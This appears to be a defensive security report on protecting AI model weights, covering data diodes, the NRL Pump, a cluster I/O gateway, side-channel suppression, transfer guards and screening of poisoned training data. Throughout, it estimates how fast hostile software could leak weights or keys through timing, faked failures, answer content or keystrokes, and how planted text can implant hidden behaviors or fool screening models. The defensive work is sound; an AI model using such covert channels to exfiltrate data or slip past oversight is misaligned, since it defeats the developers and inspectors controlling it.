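The missing certificates don't show that the faster devices are unsafe. A receiver without a light source can't transmit, whether the link runs at 10 gigabits or 100. But the buyer has to either trust the maker's claim that the module contains no light source or open one and check. An AI company that expects attacks by a state would probably want to check anyway, and could pay a laboratory to evaluate the exact version it plans to install.

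### Filtering in the diode

A plain diode passes on whatever arrives. Owl describes its cards as a protocol filtering diode, which also checks that the traffic follows an expected protocol. The cards are built around a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the maker can configure for a particular job. Owl says the cards meet the standards for protocol filtering diodes but doesn't list the rules the cards enforce.

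Pydiode's packet format shows what such rules could look like. Each packet begins with seven bytes that give the current group of packets, the number of packets in it, the packet's position and the length of its data. A filter could drop any packet whose position is higher than the number of packets in the group, or whose stated length is wrong. An attacker then couldn't use impossible values to trigger a bug in the catcher. The check has to be simple, because at 100 gigabits per second a new 9,000-byte packet arrives every 0.72 microseconds.

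On an inward diode, this filtering protects the catcher but doesn't make the weights any more secret, because the missing return path already keeps them from leaving. It also can't recognize a poisoned document that arrives in well-formed packets, so a guard has to inspect the files themselves. On an outward diode, strict packet rules could make theft somewhat harder by stopping a hostile program from hiding data in unused header fields, but the program could still hide far more in the data the packets carry.

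### How long the inbound data takes

At the link's full rate, the main deliveries from the ledger would take the following times. The last row assumes ten million hours of video at a gigabyte per hour.

| Delivery | Size | 1 Gb/s | 10 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 60 TB | 5.6 days | 13.3 hours | 80 minutes |
| Container images | 134 TB | 12 days | 30 hours | 3 hours |
| Images and video | 1 PB | 93 days | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
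| Large video library | 10 PB | 2.5 years | 93 days | 9.3 days |

Protection against loss adds to these times. At 100 gigabits per second, the training text takes 88 minutes to send with 10 percent repair data and 160 minutes to send twice.

A certified 10-gigabit diode is therefore enough for a developer of text models, and the 100-gigabit products matter mainly for video. The training text crosses overnight and the container images take a little over a day, and a longer delay would be acceptable for both. A few gigabytes of urgent firmware cross in seconds, so nearly all of the delay comes from testing the update.

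A developer that needs 100 gigabits per second could install ten certified 10-gigabit diodes side by side, because files don't depend on one another and each can go through a different diode. Story and den Besten note that some commercial diodes cost over $100,000. Ten at that price would cost a million dollars plus the servers, which is small next to the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4. If one diode failed, the other nine would keep working, at nine-tenths of the total speed. BAE Systems sells a more elaborate backup, which sends all data over two diodes at once and switches from one to the other in under six seconds.

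### Keeping up with 100 gigabits

The stated rates are for the optical hardware, and file transfers may be slower. According to Story and den Besten, who tested only up to one gigabit per second, makers publish no data on how reliably their products deliver files. The catcher caused nearly all the losses at that speed, so it is the most likely weak point at higher speeds.

A buffer gives the catcher time to catch up, but a faster link fills it sooner. By default, Linux reserves 213 kilobytes for incoming UDP data. A gigabit link fills that in 1.7 milliseconds and a 100-gigabit link in 17 microseconds. ANSSI's *Tweaking parameters* recommends about 97.5 megabytes for lidi, enough to hold 127 of the blocks lidi divides its data into. A 100-gigabit link fills even this buffer in 7.8 milliseconds.

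The processors must also be fast enough. Lidi's *Performance and fiability parameters*, the manual for a modified version of the program, says one sending thread can handle up to 3 gigabits per second and recommends several threads to reach 10 gigabits or more. If the work divided perfectly, 100 gigabits would take 34 threads on the sending side alone, most of them calculating repair packets. Simply repeating the data needs much less calculation, and a purpose-built chip could calculate the repair packets.

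Larger packets also help, because the computer does a fixed amount of work for each one. At 100 gigabits per second, raising the packet size from 1,500 to 9,000 bytes cuts the number arriving each second from 8.3 million to 1.4 million. The lidi manual recommends the larger size where the network allows it and suggests reserving processor cores for the threads that receive packets.

People who move scientific data face some of the same problems. ESnet's *100G Network Tuning*, from the network that connects US Department of Energy laboratories, advises running processors at full speed and choosing carefully which cores handle the network card. spead2's *Performance tuning*, the guide to a library for streaming radio-telescope data over UDP, warns that merely loading the Linux firewall's connection-tracking module can reduce performance by several percent. A catcher could run without that firewall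 more safely than most servers because all its outside traffic comes through one diode, but it would still need protection from other machines on the high side.

A 100-gigabit link delivers 12.5 gigabytes per second. A fast solid-state drive might sustain about 5, so the receiving server would need at least three drives writing in parallel. If writing pauses, the server can't signal the sender to slow down as it could on a two-way link, so it has to hold 12.5 gigabytes in memory for each second of the pause. A server with 500 gigabytes of free memory could absorb a 40-second pause, provided that the receiving program moves packets out of the small network buffer in time.

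### Several hundred gigabits

The simplest way to exceed 100 gigabits per second is to use more links. Garland's box has room for four, which together would carry the 10-petabyte video library in 2.3 days. Each link could have its own pitcher and catcher, so no single computer would have to handle 400 gigabits per second.

A single faster link is harder to make one-way. Fast optical links split their data among several lanes, each with its own stream of light. Patton's 100-gigabit module uses four lanes of 25 gigabits, and a 400-gigabit link can use four lanes of 100 or two of 200. For one-way use, the speed of each lane matters more than the total speed because the industry is changing how the fastest lanes start up.

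Ghiasi, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024) say in *Benefits of Optical Link Training*, a presentation to the group writing the next Ethernet standard, that existing optical links start "blind". The receiver has to adjust to the incoming light with no indication of whether the light carries good data, and it may need several resets before it succeeds. They regard this as a weakness, but it suits a diode, because the receiver needs only light from the transmitter. Nobody on the low side can see whether the receiver has locked on, so somebody on the high side has to check.

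For lanes of 200 gigabits, Ghiasi and colleagues proposed that the two ends train together. The transmitter would begin with a simple known pattern, and the receiver could request precoding, which limits long runs of errors. Each end would also signal when it was ready for data. *IEEE P802.3dj 200G per Lane PAM4 Optical PMD's* (Johnson, 2024) reports that the group had adopted this approach by July 2024. According to EXFO's *A guide to 1.6T Ethernet*, the resulting start-up procedure applies to 200-gigabit lanes in links with a total speed of 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 gigabits. D'Ambrosia (2026) reported on an Ethernet standards mailing list that the standard was still in balloting in August 2026.

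A one-way version would need equipment that can skip this exchange and use a precoding setting the installer chose in advance. Chip makers added a one-way mode for the older fault signals and could do the same here, but diodes are a tiny market next to AI data centers. Until then, a diode maker can use four 100-gigabit lanes for 400 gigabits or eight for 800. That takes more lasers and sensors than the newer lanes would, but the high-side end still needs no light source.

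## Hidden return signals: the NRL Pump and the Oxford gateway design

A data diode gives the sender no confirmation that its files arrived. An acknowledgement from the high side would solve that problem, but its timing can carry information out. In the 1990s, researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) designed the Pump, a device that returns acknowledgements while limiting how much their timing can reveal. A 2026 gateway design published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has the harder goal of cleaning all traffic that enters and leaves an AI data center.

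### Why acknowledgements leak

A sender uses acknowledgements to decide when to delete a message and when to resend it. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) describes two ways to do without them. In the first, the high side reads messages from the low side's memory, but the low side has to guess when it can delete each one. In the second, the low side writes directly into the high side's memory, but it won't detect a crash on the high side and will lose any messages it sends while the high side is down.

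An ordinary two-way link puts a buffer between the sender and the receiver. The sender gets an acknowledgement as soon as its message is in the buffer, and the receiver collects messages at its own pace. While the buffer has room, every acknowledgement takes the same short time, so the timing reveals nothing. Once the buffer is full, the sender has to wait for the receiver to collect something. The receiver is on the high side, so a hostile program there can send information to the low side by varying this delay.

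The leak therefore works only if the high side is slower than the rest of the link. This can happen because the catcher can't write to disk as fast as a 100-gigabit link delivers data, or because a hostile program slows the catcher down.

### How the Pump works

The Pump also has a buffer, with room for *n* messages, but it delays its acknowledgements to roughly match the high side's average response time over the last *m* messages. Faster acknowledgements would fill the buffer and expose the high side's timing, while slower ones would leave the high side waiting for messages. The delay barely reduces throughput, because in the long run the sender can't go faster than the receiver anyway.

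The Pump also makes each delay random. Kang and Moskowitz chose an exponential distribution, in which long delays are rare but have no upper limit. If the Pump instead picked delays evenly between zero and two seconds, any longer wait could come only from the high side, and the low side could read it without error. The averaging also hinders a hostile program. One slow response barely changes the average, so the program has to delay many messages to change it noticeably, and the higher average then slows its next signal.

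The capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which it can reliably carry information. If *T* is the shortest time, in seconds, in which the sender can get an acknowledgement, the limits are:

- Ordinary link: 1/*T* bits per second
- Pump: 1/(*nT*) bits per second

On the ordinary link, an acknowledgement either arrives or doesn't in each interval of length *T*, so each interval carries one bit. On the Pump, averaging means that a readable signal takes at least *m* intervals, and Kang and Moskowitz assume that *m* is at least as large as *n*.

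Suppose *T* is a millisecond and the buffer holds 1,000 messages. The ordinary link can then leak 1,000 bits per second, as in the earlier example of timed confirmations, and the Pump can leak one bit per second. At the Pump's rate, the one-terabyte model would take about 250,000 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take just over four minutes.

The result assumes no error messages and only one sender and one receiver, which Kang and Moskowitz consider the worst case. It also assumes that delays are whole multiples of *T*. If the low side could tell delays apart to a tenth of *T*, the ordinary link could leak about 2.6 bits per interval. The Pump's random delays should hide such small differences, but its limit isn't fully proved. Kang and Moskowitz worked through three ways of exploiting the Pump, and for the most complicated they write only that "we feel" the limit holds.

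Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues, including both of the Pump's inventors, later modeled it as a communication system with feedback in *Directed information and the NRL network pump* (2010). A longer follow-up study, *Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump*, analyzed one signaling scheme. The scheme can leak information indefinitely at a steady rate if the Pump's random delays have a maximum, but only a finite number of bits get through if they don't. A real Pump can't wait forever, so its delays have a maximum.

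### The Pump as a network device

In *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump* (1997), Kang, Moore and Moskowitz developed the idea into a box that connects two networks. An administrator lists which low-side programs may connect to which high-side ones. Inside the box, separate programs handle the two sides and share only the buffer, a count of its messages and the moving average, so a reviewer has few interactions to check.

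The box still has to tell the low side when a connection fails, and a hostile program could cause failures on purpose to send signals. Kang and colleagues set a minimum time between reconnections and log any connection that fails often. This limits the leak to about one bit per connection per interval. With ten connections and a one-minute minimum, a 256-bit key would take about 26 minutes to leak. They think no realistic device can eliminate hidden communication completely.

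Larger messages reduce the leak in bulk deliveries to an AI cluster. Suppose a 100-gigabit link carries the 60 terabytes of training text as one-gigabyte files, with one acknowledgement per file. Each file takes at least 0.08 seconds, so an ordinary link could leak 12.5 bits per second. A Pump with room for 100 files would cut that to 0.125 bits per second, or 600 bits over the 80-minute delivery, which is still enough for two encryption keys. Sending everything twice over a diode would leak nothing but take 80 minutes longer.

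A developer therefore has little reason to use a Pump for training data. It suits applications that need constant confirmation, such as copying updates from one database to another, which Kang and colleagues planned to demonstrate. It can't carry remote sessions or a model's answers, because it sends back only acknowledgements.

### A gateway for traffic in both directions

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a Secure Gateway Device designed for a possible AI treaty. An inspector would want to know that a cluster's operator isn't secretly running forbidden computations and sending out the results. In weight theft, the operator is the victim instead of the suspect, but the technical problem is similar because something inside the cluster is trying to get data past the gateway.

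The device sits on every link between the cluster and the outside world, just inside the point where the data center decrypts incoming traffic.

| Part | What it does | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Active warden | Overwrites spare header fields in each packet | Data hidden in port numbers, sequence numbers and padding |
| Coin-flip generators | Supply the warden with random values | Either party's chance to choose those values |
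| Re-timing buffer | Holds packets and releases them on a fixed schedule | Data hidden in the gaps between packets or the shape of the light signal |
| Hash processor | Sends the inspector a fingerprint of the contents | Nothing, but it creates evidence for later checks |
| Timing warden | Releases the fingerprints on its own schedule | Data hidden in the timing of the fingerprints |
| Passive optical splitters | Give each party a copy of signals it needs to check | Nothing, but they expose tampering |

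A computer that opens a connection typically picks a port from a range of about 28,000, so its choice could carry almost 15 bits of hidden data. The warden removes this data by replacing the port with a random one, and it remembers the original so that it can deliver the reply. Choosing the new value by a fixed rule would remove the hidden data just as well, but for some fields, such as the number at which a connection starts counting its data, outsiders could then predict the value and hijack the connection.

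The random values come from two generators, one for each party. Each generator commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one generator is trustworthy. The device prepares the numbers in advance to avoid delaying packets. A company guarding its own weights has no treaty partner, but it could use generators from two suppliers, so that an attacker would have to compromise both.

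### Speeds and audits

Cankaya and colleagues want the device to handle at least one 100-gigabit link, with millions of packets per second, and to scale to clusters of 100,000 chips or more. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip, such a cluster would output 200 million tokens per second. Chat services often wrap each token in about 200 bytes of labels, which would bring the total to 40 gigabytes per second and require four 100-gigabit links.

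Existing parts are fast enough. Network cards built around FPGAs, the configurable chips that Owl uses in its diode, run at 10 to 400 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one FPGA costing about $4,000 could compute fingerprints at 410 gigabits per second using 13 percent of its circuits. But they haven't yet tested the complete device in hardware, and their simulation, written in Python, ran at about 39 megabits per second. Re-timing would add 10 to 100 milliseconds of delay, which a chatbot user would hardly notice but a remote worker might.

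The fingerprints, or hashes, let the inspector check traffic later. The inspector picks a hash, and the operator has to bring the matching data to a secure facility that repeats the computation. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of detecting misreporting that affected 0.1 percent of records. The checks happen after the data has left, which matters more in a theft than under a treaty. At 40 gigabytes per second, 0.1 percent of the traffic is 40 megabytes per second, enough to move a terabyte of weights out in about seven hours.

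The link that carries the hashes is also an outbound path. If each token traveled in its own packet and the device hashed every packet separately, this link would carry 6.4 gigabytes per second, and a compromised hash processor that sent weights instead could move a terabyte in under three minutes. The operator can catch this by comparing the splitter's copy with the correct hashes. Hashing packets in groups of 100 would cut the rate to 64 megabytes per second and stop the inspector from working out the text by hashing every possible token and looking for a match. A developer without a treaty partner could keep the hashes on the high side.

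### What the gateway leaves open

Re-timing doesn't remove every timing signal. If the device releases packets in batches every 10 milliseconds, a batch on a 100-gigabit link can hold up to 625,000 small packets. The number of packets in each batch can therefore carry about 19 bits, or about 1,900 bits per second. The order of packets from different connections could carry far more. Cankaya and colleagues propose that each batch contain a fixed number of packets per connection, in an order set by the warden. Only the opening and closing of connections would then carry a signal, but quiet connections would have to send empty packets to fill their quota.

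A hostile program could also leak data by faking hardware failures. At the failure rate Meta reported for training its Llama 3 model, a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 real failures a day. The point at which an answer breaks off can carry about 13 bits, so 96 faked failures would leak about a kilobit a day. The operator could watch for unusual failure rates, or the warden could add random failures of its own, though this would annoy some customers.

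Data hidden in the content of answers is a much bigger problem. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used 200,000-chip cluster could leak 40 megabits per second this way, or a terabyte in under three days, even with the replay checks proposed in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

The design also does nothing to stop hidden messages from coming in. Prompts are free text, so an attacker could use them to send instructions to hostile software in the cluster. The design works only if all data leaving the cluster passes through the device.

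### Tolerating a small leak

Data could bypass a gateway through radio waves, power cables, cooling pipes or hidden fibers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, surveyed these routes in a three-week project. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) argues that inspectors should tolerate a leak of a few kilobits per second. Stopping every bit would be far more expensive, and a leak that slow is of little use for moving something as large as a model.

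The proposed defenses weaken hidden signals and bury them in noise. According to the Shannon–Hartley theorem, the capacity *C* of a channel in bits per second is

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

where *B* is the width of the frequency band in hertz, *S* the power of the signal and *N* the power of the noise. To hold a one-gigahertz band to one kilobit per second, the defender has to keep the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Metal enclosures weaken the signal and jammers raise the noise. With filters and sensors added, MIRI puts the parts at $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight server racks, or at most half a percent of what the racks cost. Guards and inspections are extra.

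Filters alone don't secure power cables, because commercial filters let low frequencies through. By MIRI's figures, the 64 filtered cables of one group could still carry up to 4.3 megabits per second, enough to move a terabyte in about three weeks. MIRI expects that adding deliberate noise to each cable, along with a sensor that can subtract the noise and detect signals, would cut the rate to tens of bits per second per cable. Nobody has yet built and attacked a prototype of the whole setup.

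MIRI supports its tolerance with the example of a 70-billion-parameter model, which would take "over three years" to copy at 5 kilobits per second if each parameter were stored in one byte. This is correct, since 560 billion bits divided by 5,000 bits per second is 112 million seconds, or about 3.5 years. Compressing the weights to 4 bits would halve the time. At the same rate, the one-terabyte model would take 51 years.

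But MIRI applies its limit to racks or groups of racks, and a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 174 groups of the size MIRI uses. If each group leaked 5 kilobits per second and a thief could collect it all, stealing the terabyte would take about three and a half months. A developer worried about theft would need to set one limit for the whole site.

MIRI's argument also relies on deterrence. A country that has signed a treaty loses if inspectors catch it cheating once, so even a chance of discovery may deter it. A thief who already has the weights has much less to lose. Inspections alone also wouldn't find much. MIRI estimates that taking apart ten racks could destroy tens of millions of dollars of hardware. If one rack in a hundred contained a hidden transmitter, taking apart ten would have only about a 10 percent chance of finding one.

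### Keys and algorithmic secrets

A leak rate that is harmless for weights can be far too high for smaller secrets. The table compares the leaks discussed above but excludes the content of answers.

| Leak | Rate | 1 TB of weights | 1 MB of training code | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faked failures | 1,250 bits per day | 17.5 million years | 18 years | 5 hours |
| Pump, in the one-millisecond example | 1 bit per second | 250,000 years | 3 months | 4 minutes |
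| Packets per batch | 1.9 kb/s | 130 years | 70 minutes | 0.13 seconds |
| MIRI's example rate | 5 kb/s | 51 years | 27 minutes | 0.05 seconds |
| The same rate from 174 groups | 870 kb/s | 3.5 months | 9 seconds | Under a millisecond |

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, warned against judging a leak by its capacity alone. They described a channel whose first bit takes one unit of time to send, the second two, the third four, and so on. Its long-run capacity is zero, yet four bits get through in 15 units. They proposed that designers also set a "small message criterion" for what length of message the system may leak, in what time and with what accuracy.

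For an AI company, the short messages worth stealing include encryption keys and algorithmic secrets, the methods that make its training work better than its competitors'. The company can limit the harm from a leaked key by keeping every encrypted copy of the weights inside the boundary, where a thief with the key can't reach them. It can also change its passwords and login keys often. Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect because the company can't replace a leaked training method the way it replaces a key. A few pages describing a new method might take up 10 kilobytes, which would leak in 16 seconds at 5 kilobits per second.

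## Government-certified guards

The Pump and the Oxford gateway act on packets and their timing, but neither checks whether the file inside the packets is safe to accept. A transfer guard opens the file and checks it. Governments certify guards for moving data between classified networks, and the faster guards could bring in a model's training text in a day or two. But guards can't determine whether a program is harmless or whether somebody has planted passages in the text to corrupt the model.

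### One file's path through a guard

Suppose a developer wants to bring in a file of training text. Each line is a record with a document number, a source name and the text. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) describes most of the stages such a file should go through.

The file arrives over an ordinary network connection, which ends at the guard. The guard extracts the file and discards the packets that carried it, so a malformed packet can't reach the high side. Engineers call this a protocol break.

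The guard then checks the file's type. A program renamed to end in ".txt" still begins with the bytes that mark it as a program, so the guard rejects it. A guard blocks everything by default and passes only the types its owner has approved.

Next, a parser splits each record into its fields, and a filter compares them with a schema, a written description of a valid file. The schema for this file might require:

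- a document number between 1 and 20 billion
- a source from a list of 400 approved names
- text of at most a million characters, none of them invisible
- no other fields

If the file passes, the guard writes a new file from the values it has read instead of forwarding the original. This removes anything that wasn't part of a value, such as odd spacing that spelled out a message. Rebuilding also resolves ambiguities. If a record names its source twice, the filter may use the first name and the training software the second, so an attacker could put an approved source first and a different one second. The new file has only one source name. Rebuilding can't remove a message hidden in the choice of words, a limitation that matters more for outgoing files.

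A second filter then repeats the check with different code. The NIST security control *AC-4(27) Redundant/Independent Filtering Mechanisms* (myctrl.tools) gives the example of two image filters that use different vendors' JPEG libraries. An attacker would need one image that exploits both libraries. If each filter missed one hostile file in a thousand and the misses were unrelated, both would miss one in a million. The real rate is probably higher, because a file that is hard for one filter to judge is often hard for the other.

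A related NIST control, which the Aerospace Corporation reproduces, requires the software that runs the filters to confirm before release that each one finished without errors and in the right order. The file then crosses a diode to the high side. The guard logs who sent the file, its fingerprint and each filter's result.

If the first filter sits on the low side of the diode and the second on the high side, the sender can learn that the first filter rejected a file without any signal leaving the high side. Everfox's *High Speed Guard* (2025), the data sheet for an American guard, describes this kind of feedback, in which the guard can return failed files to a queue on the sending system. The Australian guidance warns against telling senders much about failures, because an attacker could adjust the file and try again. A developer could compromise by sending the reasons for a failure only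 to its security staff.

### Raise the Bar

The US National Security Agency (NSA) sets the requirements for American guards through its Raise the Bar program. The program covers every cross-domain solution that protects classified government information and every one sold for export, according to the web page of the NSA office in charge, *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. Green Hills Software, which makes secure operating systems, dates the first version to 2018. Since 2022, a White House memorandum has required agencies to report their progress toward meeting the requirements.

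The main demands are public, and engineers abbreviate them as RAIN:

- Redundant: more than one filter checks each type of data.
- Always invoked: every file goes through every filter.
- Independent: the filters use different code.
- Non-bypassable: no route leads around the filters.

The NIST control in myctrl.tools' *AC-4(28) Linear Filter Pipelines* recommends arranging the filters in a single line, because parallel branches could let a file skip one. A cable plugged in around the guard would also bypass the filters, and Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions* extends the ban on bypasses to the hardware and the room.

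Raise the Bar also requires hardware-enforced one-way transfer where a guard connects to a less trusted network, such as the internet. In *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer*, Owl Cyber Defense expected the new rules to affect prices and performance and drive some makers out of the market. BAE Systems' *Cloud burst securing data cross domains* describes a shift from software on ordinary servers toward FPGAs, the configurable chips that some diodes use, because common operating systems are too complex to trust fully.

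BAE Systems sells such hardware. The concern predates the program, as Heckman, Schell and Reed warned in 2012 that most guards ran on systems open to software subversion. The High Speed Guard still runs on a commodity server, with an operating system derived from Red Hat Linux. Everfox strips down the operating system, moves administration to a separate machine and has the guard check its own files, typically twice a day. An attacker who took over the guard just after a check could have nearly 12 hours before the next one, enough time to move 49 terabytes at the product's top speed.

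Every new guard has to pass a laboratory assessment. Adam says that a full assessment covers every feature of the product, even those the customer won't use, and that later changes need further tests. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *X-ARBITOR*, a guard for files such as PDF and Microsoft Office documents, underwent months of laboratory testing before it was added to the NSA's list of approved products. Adam estimates that building a new solution takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. Buying an existing guard and writing new rules for it is usually faster and cheaper. Boeing's *HardwareWall cross-domain data protection* gives 180 days as the average time to deploy one.

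The full requirements are available only on Intelink, the US government's restricted information network. An AI company without access would have to trust the NSA's list without knowing exactly what products had to do to qualify. It may also be unable to buy some products. Owl Cyber Defense limits its video guards to military and intelligence use by the United States and four close allies, but offers commercial buyers a guard for XML, a text format that labels each piece of data, according to its *Cross Domain Solutions For Military and Intelligence Operations* (2025).

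Approval for one use also doesn't carry over to another. The Australian guidance calls for a new risk assessment when a guard's owner adds a new type of data or connects the guard to a different network. A guard approved for military messages would therefore need a new assessment before it handled training data, even if its hardware stayed the same.

### How fast guards work

Manufacturers state different speeds for different content. The table lists those speeds and how long the ledger's 60 terabytes of training text would take to transfer at each one.

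| Guard | Content | Stated speed | US approval | Time for 60 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everfox High Speed Guard | Streamed files | Over 9 Gb/s | Listed | 15 hours |
| Same | Files left in a folder | 1.8 to 3 TB per hour | Listed | 20 to 33 hours |
| Boeing HardwareWall | Not specified | Up to 6 Gb/s | Sold as a Raise the Bar product | 22 hours |
| Owl Cyber Defense XD Bridge ST | Structured messages | Up to 10 Gb/s | In process in May 2025 | 13 hours |
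| Owl Cyber Defense XD Guardian XML | XML messages | Up to 1 Gb/s | Certified | 5.6 days |
| Owl Cyber Defense CDFMV | Video | 18 high-definition streams | Listed in 2021 | Not applicable |

Edwards (2026), in *Everfox Unveils Updated High Speed Guard*, reported a newer version of the first product in August.

Inspection limits these speeds more than the link does. At 10 gigabits per second, a new byte arrives every 0.8 nanoseconds, enough time for a 3-gigahertz processor core to complete only 2.4 steps. Owl Cyber Defense's *Fusion V5*, the hardware sheet for one of the company's guards, lists a 12-core processor. If all 12 cores ran at 3 gigahertz, they would have about 29 steps per byte to parse the data, check it, rebuild it and check it again. That may be enough for short messages in a fixed format, but not for taking a PDF apart.

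Video guards show the difference. Eighteen streams at a gigabyte per hour each total 40 megabits per second, less than half a percent of the capacity of CDFMV's 10-gigabit connection. The product has encoder settings for outgoing video, which suggests it decodes and re-encodes every frame. Because it works on live streams, it would need over six years to pass the ledger's million hours of video.

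Forcepoint's Data Guard is a commercial product that its 2019 data sheet doesn't describe as NSA-approved. It transfers a plain data stream at 8.5 gigabits per second but files at only "200Gb/hr". At that rate, 60 terabytes of files would take 100 days if "Gb" means gigabits, or 12.5 days if it means gigabytes. The company had separate approved products for different kinds of content. ExecutiveBiz describes the High Speed Guard, which Forcepoint sold at the time, as a tool for structured files that machines exchange, and another product as the one for PDFs and other unstructured files.

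The top speeds therefore apply to simple content, and makers don't say which rules were running when they measured those speeds. Everfox supplies a language for writing rules, not ready-made rules, so a developer would have to write its own and measure the speed again.

The High Speed Guard, at its rate for files left in a folder, would take two to three days to transfer the 134 terabytes of container images and two to three weeks to transfer a petabyte of images. Both times fit the delays in the ledger. A 10-petabyte video library would take five to eight months, but running several guards in parallel could shorten that. Speed isn't the main obstacle for interactive traffic either. The High Speed Guard can pass a short message in 1.3 milliseconds, which would add less than a second to a task of 500 commands.

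### Text, code and tensor files

Plain text suits a guard well. Its format is simple enough for two teams to write small, separate parsers, and the training software only reads the text as data. Tables of numbers also suit a guard, because a schema can specify the number of columns and the range of values in each.

Source code also has a strict grammar, but the grammar doesn't show what the code will do. Training software often includes a function that deletes checkpoints more than seven days old. If someone changes "more" to "less", the program is still valid but deletes the newest checkpoints. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will stop. The same limit applies to almost any question about what programs do. Tests and human review can catch many harmful programs, but checking code against a schema can't guarantee that it's safe.

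When a guard rebuilds a signed software package, it destroys the proof of the package's origin, because a digital signature is valid only for the exact bytes the vendor signed. The guard could check the signature and pass the package unchanged, but then anything hidden inside gets through. The developer could also bring in source code, compile it on the high side and sign the result itself. This removes the need to trust the vendor's compiled file, though someone still has to review the source.

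The guard has to unpack each container image and check thousands of files separately. It also needs a limit on the unpacked size, because a small archive can expand until it fills the guard's memory. A developer could reduce the work by approving each package once and assembling the images on the high side.

Kernels, the small programs that run on accelerators, usually arrive as compiled machine code, which is harder to review than source code. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, point out that checking each kernel separately isn't enough. For example, one approved kernel might copy weights into a buffer, and another might send that buffer to a different machine. Current commercial chips don't prevent such combinations. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the chip's firmware enforce an approved order of operations, or combining many operations into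 one kernel and verifying it as a whole.

Tensor files hold large arrays of numbers, such as the weights of an open model that a developer wants to use to grade answers. Some older formats can run commands as soon as a program opens the file, so a guard should reject them. A safer format lists the name and shape of each array and then gives the raw numbers. The guard can check that a 4,096-by-4,096 array with two bytes per number takes up exactly 33,554,432 bytes. But this check doesn't test the model's behavior, so a grader that someone had altered to reward insecure code would still pass.

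The SL5 Standard relies on testing and permission instead. Only tested and signed code may run on systems with direct access to the weights, and researchers can't write and run code there interactively. Code that hasn't had a full human review can run elsewhere on the protected network, in confined environments with few privileges. The guard has to confirm that the right people signed the code, and the code's safety depends on how well they tested it.

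### Poisoned training data

Planted passages pass every type and format check, but they can teach a model a hidden behavior, such as writing insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase.

Thiergart and colleagues require a developer to receive all outside data in a staging area, physically separate from its internal systems, and hold it there until automated screening clears it. This applies to text, images, audio, video, code and prompts. Anything the screening flags goes into quarantine, where people review either all of it or a sample. OPSWAT's *The Update You Can’t Afford to Skip* describes a similar isolated area that governments and power companies use for imported software.

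Staging keeps unscreened data out, but its value depends on the screening. Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection an "open research problem" and consider the best available defenses "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". They ask developers to fund detection research but don't know whether the necessary breakthroughs will come.

The volume of text makes the problem harder. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the training text contains 15 billion documents. A detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would quarantine 15 million, and reviewing them at a minute each would take 125 people a full year. Reviewing a sample of the quarantined documents would show how often the detector raises false alarms, but wouldn't find what it missed. Suppose an attacker planted 250 documents and the detector caught 90 percent of them. If reviewers then read a million of the cleared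 documents at random, they would have about a 1 in 600 chance of seeing any of the remaining 25. According to the Australian guidance, people are also bad at spotting hidden content without technical help, and get worse as the material becomes longer or more frequent.

A language model could screen the text, but more slowly than the guard. If a small model read 200,000 tokens per second on one chip, 100 chips would need about nine days for the whole text. That delay is acceptable. The greater concern is that attackers can write text to deceive the model. Thiergart and colleagues warn that models that review code can be deceived in the same way.

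Records of origin help somewhat. Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre* (2025) summarizes advice from British, American, Australian and New Zealand agencies to use authoritative sources and keep a signed database of where data came from. A signature can show that nobody changed a document after its publisher signed it, but not that the publisher is trustworthy, and much web text comes from strangers. The SL5 Standard also has developers record which version of the detector screened each item, so they can rescan it when detection improves. If a rescan finds poisoned text after training, the developer would have to test the model for the hidden behavior or retrain it without that text.

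Much of this work happens before a file reaches the guard, and British guidance now reflects this. *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), rejects the idea that a single appliance between two networks can eliminate risk. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes the new approach as a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between zones. For an AI cluster, the pipeline would include staging, screening, the guard, the diode and code signing.

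### Access solutions for remote researchers

Access solutions don't transfer files, so no guard has to inspect documents or code. Adam notes that US defense agencies have deployed more access solutions than any other kind of cross-domain solution.

A researcher working from home would have to view the high side from the low side, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The Australian guidance calls this "browse-up" and says nobody should use it to reach classified systems from an untrusted device. An attacker who controlled the researcher's laptop could record everything on the screen and send commands that the access solution couldn't tell from the researcher's typing.

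The developer could instead open a secure office near its researchers and make it part of the high side. The SL5 Standard allows this if the office meets the same physical requirements as the data center. From that office, researchers could reach the web and their e-mail through an ordinary access solution, with screen images coming in and only keystrokes and mouse movements going out.

Keystrokes are still an outbound path. If the link allows 20 keystrokes per second and each carries about six bits, a hostile program imitating typing could leak 120 bits per second. Leaking the one-terabyte model at that rate would take 2,100 years, but leaking a 256-bit key would take two seconds. Connecting the keyboard to the low side through a hardware switch would keep high-side software from generating keystrokes. People could still type a secret into the wrong window. The Australian guidance raises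 this risk because both systems appear on one monitor, and it also warns about copying and pasting between them.

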